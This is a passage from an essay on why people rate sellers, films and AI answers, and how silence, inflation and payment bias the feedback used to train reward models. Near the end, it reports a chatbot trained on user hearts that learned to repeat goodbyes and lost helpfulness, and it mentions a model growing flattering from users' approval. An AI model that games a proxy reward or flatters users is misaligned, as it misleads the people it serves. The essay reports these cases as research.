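The theory also predicts which quality people will rate least often. Someone who wants to help later buyers has the least to tell them about a seller of average quality. Someone who wants to reward or punish a seller has the least reason to act if the seller has behaved fairly. On average, the students considered a quality of 5.14 fair. As predicted, first buyers were least likely to rate qualities of 3 or 4 when only later buyers could benefit, and qualities of 5 or 6 when only the seller was affected.

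More first buyers would pay to inform later buyers than to reward or punish sellers. When only later buyers could benefit, Lafky estimates that 6.7% of first buyers would always pay to rate, 66% would pay at some quality levels, and 27.3% never would. When only the seller was affected, the shares were 4%, 42.3% and 53.7%.

These results weaken the case for the simplest kind of warm glow. A student who simply enjoyed rating would have paid to do it as readily after a mediocre purchase as after an excellent one, and at most a few per cent behaved this way once rating cost 25 cents. The data do fit well with a slightly different kind of warm glow, in which people feel good about a rating only if they have something useful to report. The published version, *Why do people rate* (Lafky, 2014), divides raters' motives into concern for buyers and concern for sellers, and either could include some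 pleasure in the act of rating.

Even a very weak motive is enough to make someone rate when rating is free, and nine in ten people in the free sessions did. An eBay rating took some time, while a chatbot's thumbs-up takes a second, so warm glow could matter more for a thumbs-up than it did for Lafky's students who paid 25 cents to rate.

### Private rewards on MovieLens

MovieLens users improve their own film recommendations by rating films, a private reward that neither eBay nor Lafky offered. Jian and MacKie-Mason, in *Incentive-Centered Design for User-Contributed Content*, call the benefit to everyone else a side effect. Their other example is del.icio.us, where people saved web bookmarks for their own use and shared them with the public unless they opted out. Users of such sites may not know or care that they are providing a public good.

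In a survey by Harper and colleagues, MovieLens users named better recommendations for themselves as a main reason for rating. People have little reason to invent such a self-interested answer. But the researchers found no clear link in their model between this benefit and how much people rated, so either the survey answers exaggerated the motive or the model was a poor measure of it.

Users of other sites have described nobler motives. The New Republic's *Scholarly Research Can Explain Why You Left Feedback on Someone's eBay Page* reports on Sonja Utz's survey of 343 regular users of Yopi, a German product-review site. Altruism came first among their motives, ahead of the pleasure of interaction, moral obligation and reputation. But the survey asked them to judge statements such as "I want to gain status within the community", which people may be reluctant to endorse even when it is true.

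Films also allow a version of the test comparing 5 ratings with 5,000. When MovieLens had about 9,000 films, nearly 50,000 users had rated *Pulp Fiction*, while ten films had no ratings at all. Rating a film with few ratings helps others more, because the site needs the data and can still recommend the film to almost everyone. It also takes more work, because users must search through many titles to find such a film that they have seen. Lafky mentions some evidence from a MovieLens experiment that users who appeared more altruistic in a survey were more likely to rate these films.

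That experiment, reported in *Social Comparisons and Contributions to Online Communities* (Chen, Harper and colleagues, 2009), tested whether people rate more when they learn what others do. The researchers sent newsletters to nearly 400 users, according to IGERT, an American graduate training programme. One group learned how many films the median user in their cohort had rated. A second learned the average user's net benefit, roughly what a person gets out of the site minus the time and effort they put in. A control group read only about their own past ratings. The researchers used the newsletters and new shortcuts on the site to invite everyone to rate films, correct the film database or invite a friend, then followed them for a month.

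Users who learned they were below the median increased their monthly ratings by 530%, while those who learned they were above it cut theirs by 62%. Someone who had rated 10 films a month would have rated 63 in the first case and about 4 in the second.

Both changes are the opposite of what pure altruism predicts. A pure altruist would, if anything, rate less after learning that others had rated more films, and rate more after learning that they had rated fewer. Warm glow that depended only on a person's own ratings would not explain the changes either. The users seem to have treated the median as a guide to how much they should rate. In the participation condition, then, w depends partly on what a person believes is normal.

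The large percentages don't guarantee that a site gains ratings overall. Suppose a light user goes from 1 rating a month to 6.3 while a heavy user goes from 50 to 19. The site then loses about 26 ratings a month. It could avoid this by telling only light users about the median.

Users in the second group who learned that their net benefit was above average mainly did things that help others. In an early version of the study, Chen, Harper and colleagues (2007) report that these users made 94% of the new updates to the film database. Correcting a film's details does little for the person who does it, so they seem to have been giving back to a site they had benefited from. Chen and colleagues assume in their model that people get no private reward from updating the database, but concede that some may find it fun or feel a warm glow.

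### OpenAssistant's volunteers

Among the people who label AI answers, OpenAssistant's volunteers look most like Andreoni's donors, since they were unpaid and usually weren't looking for an answer of their own. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset of 161,443 messages and 461,292 quality ratings produced by more than 13,500 volunteers. They averaged about 34 ratings each, although some contributed far more than others.

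In their survey of contributors, 89.1% of respondents were men, and the median age was 26. If the people who enjoy this kind of work are mostly young men, a reward model trained on their labels will learn young men's preferences, however careful and generous they are. So warm glow can provide a developer with free labels, but the labelers may be an unusual group.

The volunteers may have had other rewards. The project aimed to build an open alternative to ChatGPT, so volunteers who wanted to use such a model had a stake in its success. A leaderboard on the site gave prolific contributors some recognition. Some may also have been curious about how developers train chatbots. Neither contribution counts nor data on age and sex can separate these motives from warm glow.

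The dataset could still support a version of the altruism test. Most of its messages were in English or Spanish, so a Hungarian volunteer who also spoke English could help more by working in Hungarian, where labels were scarcer. If bilingual volunteers moved to the smaller language as the English section filled up, that would be evidence that they cared about G. If they stayed in English, warm glow, habit or a wish to climb the leaderboard would be a more likely explanation. Researchers would have to allow for the number of tasks available in each language, since volunteers can only rank replies that have already been written.

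### Why people vote on Arena

Users of Arena, the voting site first called Chatbot Arena, each contribute far less. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, counted about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three votes per user. They expected most users to be hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models. They did not measure why people voted, so the importance of each motive on the site remains unknown.

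Curiosity is one plausible reason to vote. Arena hides the names of the two models until the visitor has voted, and someone who has just read an impressive answer will want to know which model wrote it. Airbnb's guests hurried to write reviews for a similar reason. But a vote for either answer reveals the names, so curiosity gives visitors no reason to read carefully. Arena could measure the effect of curiosity by giving a random half of its visitors a button that reveals the names without a vote. If those visitors voted much less often, curiosity would explain many of Arena's votes.

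Free access to expensive models explains why people visit Arena better than it explains why they vote, unless they vote out of gratitude. Some MovieLens users contributed in return after learning how much they had gained from the site, which is encouraging. Arena could test a similar message by telling some visitors what their answers would have cost elsewhere, then comparing how often they and other visitors vote.

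Curiosity and free use bring in votes for both sides, but a stake in the result is more dangerous because it affects which answer a person chooses. Someone who works for a developer, or just likes its products, may recognise its model's style and vote for that model regardless of the answer's quality.

Warm glow may account for some of what remains, but the test with 5 and 5,000 ratings is hard to apply here. The site chooses which two models a visitor sees, so an altruist can't seek out the model whose ranking would benefit most from another vote. That benefit varies a great deal. Suppose a model wins half of its comparisons. The margin of error on its win rate is about 10 percentage points after 100 votes and about 1 point after 10,000. One more vote narrows the margin a thousand times as much at 100 votes as at 10,000. A visitor who cared only about accurate rankings would vote eagerly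 on new models and lose interest as their votes accumulated, but would have to know which models were new.

People's feelings about voting may also depend on what they think Arena is. It began as a university research project, became a company, and raised $100 million from investors in 2025. A visitor who still thinks of it as a research project may get more warm glow from voting than one who knows that it sells data to AI labs.

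### Votes from Stack Exchange and Reddit

Developers have also trained reward models on votes that people cast for other reasons, including votes on Stack Exchange's question-and-answer sites and Reddit's discussion forums. Users of both vote answers or comments up and down, which moves the popular ones towards the top of the page.

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) trained reward models first on votes from both sites and then on smaller sets of preference labels. They gave each Stack Exchange answer a score of log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to a whole number, and added a point if the asker had accepted it. An accepted answer with 30 upvotes would score 6, and another answer to the same question with 6 upvotes would score 3. The pair then serves as a preference label for the first answer, although perhaps none of the voters compared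 the two.

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset contains about 385,000 such pairs from Reddit. Older comments have had more time to collect votes, so the dataset includes a pair only if the newer comment had the higher score. This removes one advantage unrelated to quality, but a comment still benefits if it reached the top of the page early and was then the only one that many people read.

The people who cast these votes had more in common with eBay's traders than Arena's visitors do. They were judging something a person had written, and on Stack Exchange an upvote earns the author reputation points. A reader who has fixed a computer with the help of an answer can therefore reward the stranger who wrote it, which is the strong reciprocity that Diekmann and colleagues described. The author can't tell who voted, so voters run little risk of retaliation. But a voter loses a reputation point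 for downvoting an answer, and as with Lafky's 25 cents, even a small loss may discourage people with mild complaints.

An altruistic reader would look for good answers that others had overlooked, since another upvote for the top answer changes almost nothing. Someone who votes for the pleasure of it has no such reason to scroll down. Neither dataset records which kind of reader cast a vote, or whether the vote was for accuracy, kindness or a good joke. Someone who upvotes a Reddit comment because it made them laugh has rated it honestly, but a reward model trained on that vote may learn that jokes are good answers to serious questions.

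## Silence: what missing ratings hide

Readers who scroll past a Reddit comment without voting leave no trace in the data, and neither do eBay buyers who never rate their seller. People are more likely to rate after some experiences than after others, which distorts the picture the ratings give. Economists call this distortion reporting bias. If people stayed silent at random, the missing ratings would only make that picture less precise.

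Whether a buyer leaves a rating almost certainly depends on how the sale went. In the participation condition, the time a rating takes (c) is about the same after a good sale as after a bad one, but the rewards differ. A satisfied eBay buyer could hope for praise in return, while a disappointed one might fear retaliation, so the same person might rate the good sale and not the bad one. Courtesy also favours praise over complaint. Anger encourages complaints and grows with disappointment, so we should expect to hear least from buyers who were only slightly let down.

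Suppose 210 of 1,000 buyers are unhappy. If 80% of the 790 happy buyers leave positive ratings and 3% of the unhappy buyers leave negative ones, there will be 632 positive ratings and 6 negative ones, so 99% of the ratings will be positive. A shopper who assumed these ratings represented all buyers would expect about 1% of sales to go badly, when the true figure is 21%. Of the 362 buyers who left no rating, 204 are unhappy, or 56%.

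### Inferring dissatisfaction from silence

Dellarocas and Wood (2008), in *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback*, tried to estimate how many unhappy traders were missing from eBay's ratings. They used 51,062 auctions of rare coins from April to September 2002. Buyers rated in 67.8% of these sales and sellers in 77.5%, and about 99% of the ratings on each side were positive. In 11.8% of the sales, neither side rated.

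Their method works because both traders in an eBay sale could leave a rating. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that every sale either pleases both traders or disappoints both, that disappointed traders never rate, and that happy traders decide independently whether to rate. Out of 1,000 sales, buyers rate 680, sellers rate 680, and both rate 578. Any sale that a seller rated must have been a happy one, and buyers rated 578 of those 680, or 85%. If buyers rate 85% of happy sales and left 680 ratings, there must have been 800 happy sales. The other 200 sales were disappointing, though none of them received a rating.

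On the coin auctions, this shortcut gives a figure of only about 8%. But many sales disappoint just one side, and to detect these, Dellarocas and Wood also needed the few hundred sales in which somebody complained. They assumed that each trader had a good, mediocre or bad experience and either reported it truthfully, as a positive, neutral or negative rating, or kept quiet. They then searched for the rates of satisfaction and reporting that best explained how often each combination of ratings and silences occurred.

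Reciprocity complicates the calculation, because replies increase the number of sales that both sides rate. Their most detailed model therefore used the dates of the ratings, and let one trader's rating change the other's chance of rating afterwards. It produced these estimates for buyers:

| Buyer's experience | Share of sales | Chance of reporting it, if the seller had not yet rated |
|---|---|---|
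| Satisfied | 78.9% | 67.7% |
| Mildly dissatisfied | 20.4% | 2.6% |
| Very dissatisfied | 0.7% | 78.6% |

So about 21% of buyers and 14% of sellers were at least mildly dissatisfied. Buyers were dissatisfied with nearly 10,800 sales but left only 354 neutral or negative ratings, which means about 3% of dissatisfied buyers spoke up. Nearly all of the unreported dissatisfaction was mild. Very dissatisfied buyers were rare but usually spoke up, though the 78.6% estimate is based on so few of them that the true figure could be anywhere from about 52% to 97%.

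In the model, reciprocity also keeps some buyers silent. Once a seller had left praise, a satisfied buyer was about 3.3 times as likely to rate at any given moment, while a mildly dissatisfied buyer's chance of reporting fell by almost two-thirds. Very dissatisfied buyers became about 2.5 times as likely to complain. Dellarocas and Wood suggest that these buyers felt safer because the seller had already given their one rating and could no longer use it to retaliate.

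The 21% estimate depends on traders having rated honestly. Some did not, such as the buyers who later praised sellers in public while giving them the lowest anonymous stars. The model would count such buyers as satisfied, so the true share of unhappy buyers could be higher. It could also be lower if newcomers seldom rate and often trade with each other, because both sides would then often stay silent for reasons unrelated to the sale, and the model would count some of that silence as disappointment. A buyer's dissatisfaction also doesn't always mean the seller was bad, since some buyers had misunderstood how eBay worked.

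In another version of the model, very dissatisfied buyers were much more willing to leave a negative rating if the seller already had some, as Resnick and Zeckhauser had conjectured in 2002. A poor seller may therefore keep a clean record for a long time and then quickly collect several complaints.

### Counting silence against the seller

Dellarocas and Wood urged rating sites to publish the number of sales that received no rating. Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, used eBay's internal records to build a measure that includes those sales. They divided a seller's number of positive ratings by their total number of sales.

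Suppose two sellers each have 180 positive ratings and 2 negative ones, but the first made 240 sales and the second 400. eBay's usual percentage leaves out sales without ratings, so it is 98.9% for both. The new measure divides positive ratings by all sales, which gives 75% and 45%. The usual percentage barely distinguished the sellers in Nosko and Tadelis's data, from 2011 to 2014, because more than 90% of them had at least 98% positive ratings. Yet more sales ended in a dispute than in a negative rating. By then sellers could no longer give buyers negative ratings, so fear of retaliatory ratings can't explain why so many unhappy buyers kept quiet.

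Nosko and Tadelis tested the measure in an experiment on eBay. For a randomly chosen group of shoppers, search results gave more prominence to sellers who scored well on it. These shoppers were more likely to buy on eBay again than shoppers who saw the usual results. Because the group was chosen at random, this is good evidence that buyers' silence was related to the quality of service. The measure probably worked better because sellers could not see their scores. If eBay had published them, sellers would have had a reason to pester satisfied buyers for ratings, and high scores would partly have reflected that pestering.

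Biased ratings can still be useful to shoppers who know how to read them. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, fitted a model of buyers' learning to eBay's records and found that 25 sales were enough to identify a seller's type with more than 95% accuracy. A bias that affects all sellers equally leaves them in the right order. If happy buyers rate 80% of the time and unhappy ones 3%, a seller who disappoints one buyer in twenty will get complaints in 0.2% of ratings, and a seller who disappoints every second buyer will get them in 3.6%. Both records look excellent, but the second has 18 times the share of complaints. But at these rates a shopper would need far more than 25 sales to tell the two sellers apart reliably. How fast people learn therefore depends on how often unhappy buyers complain, and Hui and colleagues had to take some of their model's values from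 a survey.

### Rating inflation

People who do rate may also become more generous over time. *Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) found that buyers' average ratings of sellers had risen substantially in five online marketplaces. Better service could explain part of the rise, but an earlier version of the paper, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (2017), estimated that lower standards among raters accounted for at least 35-45% of the rise in one marketplace.

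"Reputation Inflation" traces the pressure to give high ratings to raters' wish not to harm the person they are rating. How much a rating harms someone depends on what everyone else gives. If most workers get four stars, a four is harmless. Once a few kind raters start giving fives for ordinary work, a four begins to look like a complaint, and more raters switch to five to avoid doing damage. This can happen even if nobody fears retaliation. When the marketplace introduced a new form of private feedback, raters were candid. After the site made this feedback public, those scores began to inflate too.

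A chatbot has no livelihood to lose, so this pressure should be weaker on people who rate AI answers. These raters still differ in generosity, and the format of the question determines whether those differences matter.

### What a comparison cancels

Preference labels have an advantage over eBay's ratings because a rater's general generosity, like politeness, cancels out when one reward is subtracted from the other. Two annotators may disagree about whether a response is "good" or "mediocre", but neither has to give it a numerical score.

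A thumbs-up is an absolute judgment, so it depends on the rater's standards as well as the answer's quality. Suppose answer A has a true score of 0 and answer B a score of 1. Generous users add 2 to the score, strict users subtract 1, and the Bradley-Terry curve converts the total into the chance of a thumbs-up. If the product shows A to generous users and B to strict ones, A gets a thumbs-up 88% of the time and B only 50%, even though both groups would choose B 73% of the time in a direct comparison. The developer can avoid this error by showing both answers to the same mix of users. But in ordinary use people choose their own topics, and users who ask for poems may be more generous than those who ask for tax advice.

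Comparisons don't solve the other half of the problem, which is who answers and about what. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users prefer short answers and 400 prefer long ones. If 5% of the first group and 20% of the second compare two answers, the developer gets 30 votes for short answers and 80 for long ones. A reward model fitted to these votes will score long answers 0.98 higher, even though every vote is honest and no rater is too generous or too strict. A model fitted to the preferences of all 1,000 users would score short answers 0.41 higher.

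A developer who knows the two response rates can correct for them by counting each vote from the first group 20 times and each vote from the second 5 times, which restores the 600 and the 400. But the developer must also know which group each user belongs to, including the users who never vote. The correction also fails if the voters in a group have different tastes from the non-voters.

Selection by prompt is harder to correct. If nobody compares answers to a certain type of question, the developer has no votes to reweight, and the reward model has to extrapolate from votes on other types.

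### How few users click

eBay's buyers were talkative compared with the users of chatbots. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, followed 372 professional developers who used a coding assistant inside Google for nine weeks. In about 36,000 turns of conversation, the developers clicked a thumbs button about 200 times, or 0.6%. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can hold a finger on a message to send it a heart, and about 0.1% of messages get one, as Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*.

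Because so few answers get a click, the users who don't click could think almost anything. On eBay, 67.8% of coin buyers left a rating and 99% of those ratings were positive, so at least 67% of all buyers left praise, whatever the rest thought. But if 0.6% of answers get a click and every click is a thumbs-up, the share of good answers could be anything from 0.6% to 100%.

The people who click are also unlikely to be typical. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Claude, cautions that users who click the thumbs buttons are self-selected, and that very helpful and very problematic exchanges may both be over-represented. Dellarocas and Wood found the same pattern on eBay, where people were least likely to report mild disappointment.

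At Meta, Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict whether a message would get a heart. They labelled messages with a heart 1 and all others 0, so a good but unremarkable answer could get the same label as a terrible one. Nosko and Tadelis had also counted silence as a bad sign, but most satisfied buyers on eBay left ratings, whereas silence was the normal response at Meta, where 999 messages in 1,000 got no heart.

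The reward model nonetheless predicted hearts well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate at which users sent them. New users who sent more hearts on their first day were also somewhat more likely to still be using Meta AI in their second week, so hearts had some connection with lasting satisfaction. But hearts came disproportionately from conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and people often sent one to say goodbye. Messages that contained "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart.

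Han and colleagues then trained language models with this reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested them on users. The version that gave the most weight to hearts received 28% more hearts, up from about 0.10% to 0.13% of messages. The share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and it sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had shown no sign of leaving. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%. A version with a third of that weight received 9.7% more hearts, and its helpfulness score fell by 4%.

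In the GPT-4o episode, users' liking for agreeable answers probably made the model more flattering. At Meta, the model learned to say goodbye because users sent hearts at the end of pleasant chats and training taught it to imitate those endings, though users had no special liking for being dismissed. The reward model also gave lower scores to justified refusals, because people rarely send hearts to refusals. Filtering the training data barely reduced this problem, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to counteract it.

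### What users say in their next message

Many users who ignore the buttons react in words. Nam and colleagues used a language model to judge the tone of the developers' messages and found a reaction in about 8% of turns (about 7% negative and 1% positive), more than 13 times as many as had a click. Human readers agreed with the model in 75% of the cases they checked.

Public logs of chatbot conversations show a similar imbalance. For *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024), one of the researchers read 223 conversations and found feedback in 77 of them. Only 9 of the 101 separate reactions were positive. Most of the others repeated the request, asked for clarification or pointed out a mistake. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that positive feedback makes up 1.25% of users' messages in its data, since satisfied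 users often end the conversation without comment.

This is the reverse of eBay's bias, and the participation condition explains why. An eBay buyer who complained gained nothing and risked a bad rating in return, whereas a chatbot user who writes "no, I meant the other file" may get a better answer within seconds. So r is large and positive for criticism and close to zero for thanks. Suppose 800 of 1,000 answers satisfy the user, 2% of satisfied users say thank you, and 30% of dissatisfied users object. The developer sees 16 thanks and 60 objections, so 79% of the feedback is negative although 80% of the answers satisfied the user. Of the 924 users who say nothing, about 85% are satisfied.

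It would therefore be misleading here to count silence as a bad sign, but some silent users gave up, so it would also be wrong to count silence as approval. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), a study of a small model that learns from its users' reactions, avoids both mistakes because its labelling instructions treat silence, and moving on without comment, as no clear verdict.

Dellarocas and Wood's method is hard to apply to chatbots because it needs two raters, and a chatbot does not rate its user. Thumbs ratings and written reactions might serve as a substitute, as two signals about the same answer. But only 32 turns in Nam and colleagues' data had both a thumbs rating and a clearly positive or negative message. The two signals are also not independent, because a user annoyed enough to click is more likely to complain in words.

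### How noisy the reactions are

Finding feedback in conversations is error-prone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a language model to extract 173,859 examples of feedback from a large collection of chats. When they checked the method against their own reading, only 58 of the 134 reactions it had found were correct, and it had missed 43 real ones. They still got better answers from models trained on the positive examples, which a human judge preferred to the original models in 69% to 81.5% of comparisons. But the models were not chatbots before this training, so almost any decent conversations might have improved them.

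Users can also praise a model for the wrong thing. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, examined two public collections of chats. In the Chatbot Arena collection, the prompts that led to praise were of lower quality than average. Many came from users who were trying to get a model to break its safety rules and praised it when it complied. In WildChat, where people used a chatbot for everyday tasks, praise tended to follow clear and demanding prompts. Praise is therefore better evidence of a good answer in some collections than in others. When the researchers used the content of users' complaints to write better answers and trained a model on them, the model improved on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

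Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend replied in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) that complaints are more useful than such tests suggest. They took answers from a strong model and planted errors in them, for instance by deleting the condition from a database command so that it would erase every user instead of only the inactive ones. They asked two other models to improve the answers, with and without a simulated complaint. The larger model fixed 86.3% of the errors without the complaint and 95.6% with it, while the smaller model fixed 42.7% without it and 77.9% with it.

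With complaints from real conversations, the shares rose from 70% to 89% and from 26% to 53%. These figures are less certain because another language model judged whether each problem had been fixed, and on real conversations its judgments agreed only weakly with a person's. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had an AI judge compare the two answers in cases where only the one written with the complaint had fixed the problem. The judge preferred that answer just 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. If AI judges miss what users noticed, developers who rely on them to test whether user feedback is useful may throw away good data.

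Even an accurate complaint may apply to only one person. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan gives useful feedback about their own dinner, but a reward model that learned to prefer vegan recipes for everyone would be worse. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' automatic filter classified only 47.9% of the complaints as applicable to all users who asked the same question.

### Ties and skipped comparisons

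Paid annotators usually can't stay silent and still be paid. The closest they can come is calling a comparison a tie, or skipping it where the task allows.

Developers who discard ties repeat the mistake of reading only the ratings that eBay buyers left. Suppose 100 annotators compare two answers, and 30 choose A, 10 choose B and 60 see no difference. Without the ties, A appears to win 75% of the time, and the fitted reward gap is 1.1. If each tie counts as half a vote for each answer, A wins 60% of the time and the gap is 0.4. A reward model trained without the ties will score A as clearly better, even though most annotators found the answers equally good. Forcing a choice doesn't necessarily solve this, because people who see no difference may choose by length or layout, and the reward model will then learn to reward those features.

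A tie also doesn't show whether the two answers were equally good or equally bad. The subtraction that removes an annotator's generosity also removes this information, so a reward model trained only on comparisons can't learn that both answers were useless. Chatbot Arena lets voters say that both answers are bad, which an ordinary preference label can't record.

Skips resemble eBay's silence more closely because they depend on the annotator's experience of the task. A long legal question takes more effort than a request for a birthday message, so an annotator who earns the same for either has a reason to skip the legal question. The developer then receives careful labels on birthday messages but few labels on legal questions. Unlike eBay's shoppers, the developer can count the skips and pay more for the questions annotators avoid.

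## Payment: what it adds and what it may displace

A developer that pays more for the questions annotators avoid assumes the money will add to their other reasons for doing the work. The participation condition rests on the same assumption, since it adds the payment (p) to warm glow (w) and the other rewards. But a payment may also reduce w, an effect economists call crowding out.

Suppose a buyer gets 6 cents' worth of warm glow from leaving a rating that takes 5 cents' worth of time. The site then offers 2 cents per rating, and the buyer's warm glow falls to 2 cents. The total is now 4 cents, less than the buyer's time is worth, so the buyer stops rating. An offer of 5 cents would raise the total to 7 cents, and the buyer would start rating again. But if the site later ends the payments and the warm glow doesn't recover, a buyer who used to rate for free will no longer rate at all.

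### Why a reward might backfire

Psychologists have proposed two explanations for how payment may displace other motives, and *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* (Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) applies both to the people who produce data for AI. One is that people infer their own motives from what they do. Someone who has always rated sellers out of a wish to help, and is now paid for it, may conclude that they do it for the money. The other is that people want to feel they are acting by choice, and a reward with conditions attached makes a favour feel like an obligation. If this second explanation is right, deadlines and close supervision could weaken the wish to help even without payment.

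The best-known experiment, from 1973, involved preschool children who already enjoyed drawing. Some were promised a reward for drawing, some received one as a surprise, and some got nothing. Afterwards, the children who had been promised a reward spent significantly less of their free time drawing than the others. Judges also gave slightly lower ratings to the pictures these children had drawn for the reward. The surprise reward had no such effect, so the harm seems to come from working for a reward rather than from receiving one.

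Economists took up the question because of blood donation. In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), the British social researcher Richard Titmuss compared Britain, where donors gave blood without pay, with the United States, where many sold it. Titmuss argued that payment would put off people who wanted to give and attract people with a reason to hide an illness. But the two countries differed in many other ways, so the comparison couldn't isolate the effect of payment.

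Mellström and Johannesson (2008) tested the idea in Gothenburg, Sweden, by inviting 262 people to take the health check for new blood donors. Offering 50 kronor (about $7) cut the share of women who agreed from 52% to 30%, but made no significant difference among men. When women could give the money to charity, 53% agreed.

In *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini varied how much they paid participants. They gave 160 Israeli students a 50-question test and a fixed fee for coming. Students who earned nothing extra answered about 28 questions correctly. Those who earned a tenth of a shekel per correct answer, a trivial sum, answered 23 correctly, and those who earned one shekel or three answered between 34 and 35. In another experiment, pairs of school pupils went door to door collecting for charity. Unpaid pairs collected 239 shekels on average, pairs who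 received a bonus worth 1% of what they raised collected 154, and pairs with a 10% bonus collected 219.

Participants in both experiments did worst with the smallest payment. The students who took the test worked harder once the pay was substantial, but the pupils who were collecting for charity collected less than the unpaid pairs even at the higher rate, perhaps because they had cared more about their task than the students did about the test. A developer that offered users a fraction of a cent for each thumbs-up might therefore get fewer clicks than one that just asked.

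Gneezy and Rustichini also found that the effect can continue after the money is removed. When six Israeli day-care centres began to fine parents for collecting their children late, parents apparently came to see lateness as something they could buy. Lateness roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the centres dropped the fine.

### Paying for ratings in a laboratory market

A seller can pay for ratings with a rebate, which the buyer gets for leaving any rating, good or bad. Li and Xiao (2010), in *Money Talks?*, tested rebates with 214 people in a ten-round trading game. If there was no purchase, the buyer and seller each ended the round with 35 units of play money. If the buyer bought and the seller shipped, both had 50. If the buyer bought and the seller didn't ship, the seller had 60 and the buyer had 10.

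The buyer could then report on the seller, which cost 5 units in one version of the game and 10 in another. In a third version reporting cost 10, but the seller could promise beforehand to cover 5. Buyers reported on 32% of purchases when reporting cost 5, 10% when it cost 10, and 28% when it cost 10 and the seller had promised the rebate. The rebate therefore worked about as well as a lower cost, with no obvious sign of crowding out. It didn't make reports less honest either, since nearly all of them matched what the seller had done. The reports contained no text, so the experiment couldn't test whether paid raters write less.

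Cheaper reporting also made the record more positive and, in this case, more accurate. When reporting cost 10 units, buyers reported 40% of the orders that never arrived but only 4% of those that did. About 12 of the 17 reports therefore concerned missing goods, although sellers had shipped 81% of orders. When reporting cost 5 units, buyers reported 50% of missing orders and 28% of the others. Missing goods then accounted for about 25% of reports, much closer to their 16% share of orders.

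The bias in this game is the opposite of eBay's, where satisfied buyers left feedback and mildly dissatisfied ones didn't. Li and Xiao point out that their sellers couldn't rate buyers, so buyers didn't have to fear retaliation. A missing order was also clearly the seller's fault, whereas on eBay it might have been the post office's.

Buyers could also judge a seller by whether they offered a rebate. Sellers who offered one shipped 86% of the time, compared with 57% for those who could have offered one but didn't. Buyers seemed to expect this, buying 84% of the time with a rebate and 36% without.

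### A dollar for a rating on eBay

In *A Dollar for Your Thoughts*, Cabral and Li (2012) tested rebates on real eBay buyers. In 2010 and 2011 they auctioned identical USB drives from two seller accounts, at an average price of $3.82. Some listings offered $1 or $2 back for "honest feedback", and others offered no rebate. They shipped some drives immediately and held others for two weeks, which gave those buyers a reason to complain.

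| Shipping | Rebate | Sales | Buyers who rated | Positive | Neutral or negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | None | 46 | 35 (76%) | 35 | 0 |
| Fast | $1 | 29 | 23 (79%) | 23 | 0 |
| Fast | $2 | 15 | 14 (93%) | 14 | 0 |
| Slow | None | 20 | 12 (60%) | 7 | 5 |
| Slow | $1 | 16 | 12 (75%) | 9 | 3 |
| Slow | $2 | 15 | 11 (73%) | 10 | 1 |

Even a rebate worth half the price of the drive produced few extra ratings, and the increase wasn't statistically significant once Cabral and Li controlled for other differences between sales. The rebate seems to have had more influence on what buyers said, and Cabral and Li wrote that "you can buy feedback but you cannot buy unbiased feedback". Among buyers who had waited two extra weeks, 25% complained when there was no rebate (five complaints) and 7% when there was a $2 rebate (one complaint). With so few complaints, the size of the effect is very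 uncertain.

Gratitude explains the buyers' restraint better than fear of retaliation does. The buyers had no reason to fear retaliation, because the sellers always left praise promptly and eBay no longer let sellers leave anything else. The published version of *A Dollar for Your Thoughts* likewise concludes that the results fit reciprocity better than rational self-interest.

For the first few months, a research assistant mistakenly paid the $1 rebate before buyers had rated, so buyers could keep it without leaving a rating. Buyers left ratings in 48 of 60 sales in that period, and in 48 of 60 in the next, when they had to rate to get the rebate. This suggests that they weren't rating for the dollar, but the comparison is a weak test because about half of the sales in the second period carried no rebate.

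### When the platform pays

Airbnb paid for reviews itself, so guests had no reason to thank the host for the money. Between 2014 and 2016, it randomly selected listings without reviews and offered their guests a $25 coupon to write one if they hadn't done so within about nine days of leaving. Guests at the other unreviewed listings got an ordinary reminder. According to *More Reviews May Not Help*, the coupon raised the share of stays with a review by 53%, to 37%. The average rating fell, and the share of reviews with negative text rose by one percentage point.

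Airbnb's coupon made reviews less positive, partly because it drew in people who would otherwise have stayed silent, and these people tend to be less enthusiastic. The eBay sellers' rebate probably made reviews more positive. *More Reviews May Not Help* suggests that buyers may give a kinder rating in return for a seller's rebate. The effect depends on more than who pays, though. *Extrinsic versus Intrinsic Rewards for Contributing Reviews in an Online Platform* describes a review platform that suddenly began to pay for reviews, which then became significantly more positive relative to reviews on Amazon.

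The less biased reviews that Airbnb paid for did little for the company. Each extra review brought a listing 9.1% more bookings over the next 120 days, but for shorter stays, so there was no measurable gain in revenue. Later guests were no more satisfied. The paid reviews added little to what guests could see, because most of the listings would soon have been reviewed anyway, and because Airbnb showed no star rating until a listing had three ratings, then rounded the average to the nearest half star.

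Payment can also reduce the bias that arises when some people don't leave reviews. *Incentives Can Reduce Bias in Online Reviews* reports an experiment in which some workers on Mechanical Turk had to review their employer and others could choose whether to. Overall, the voluntary reviews differed from the compulsory ones. A relatively high payment narrowed the gap, as did an appeal to help others, which cost nothing.

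### Money and social norms together

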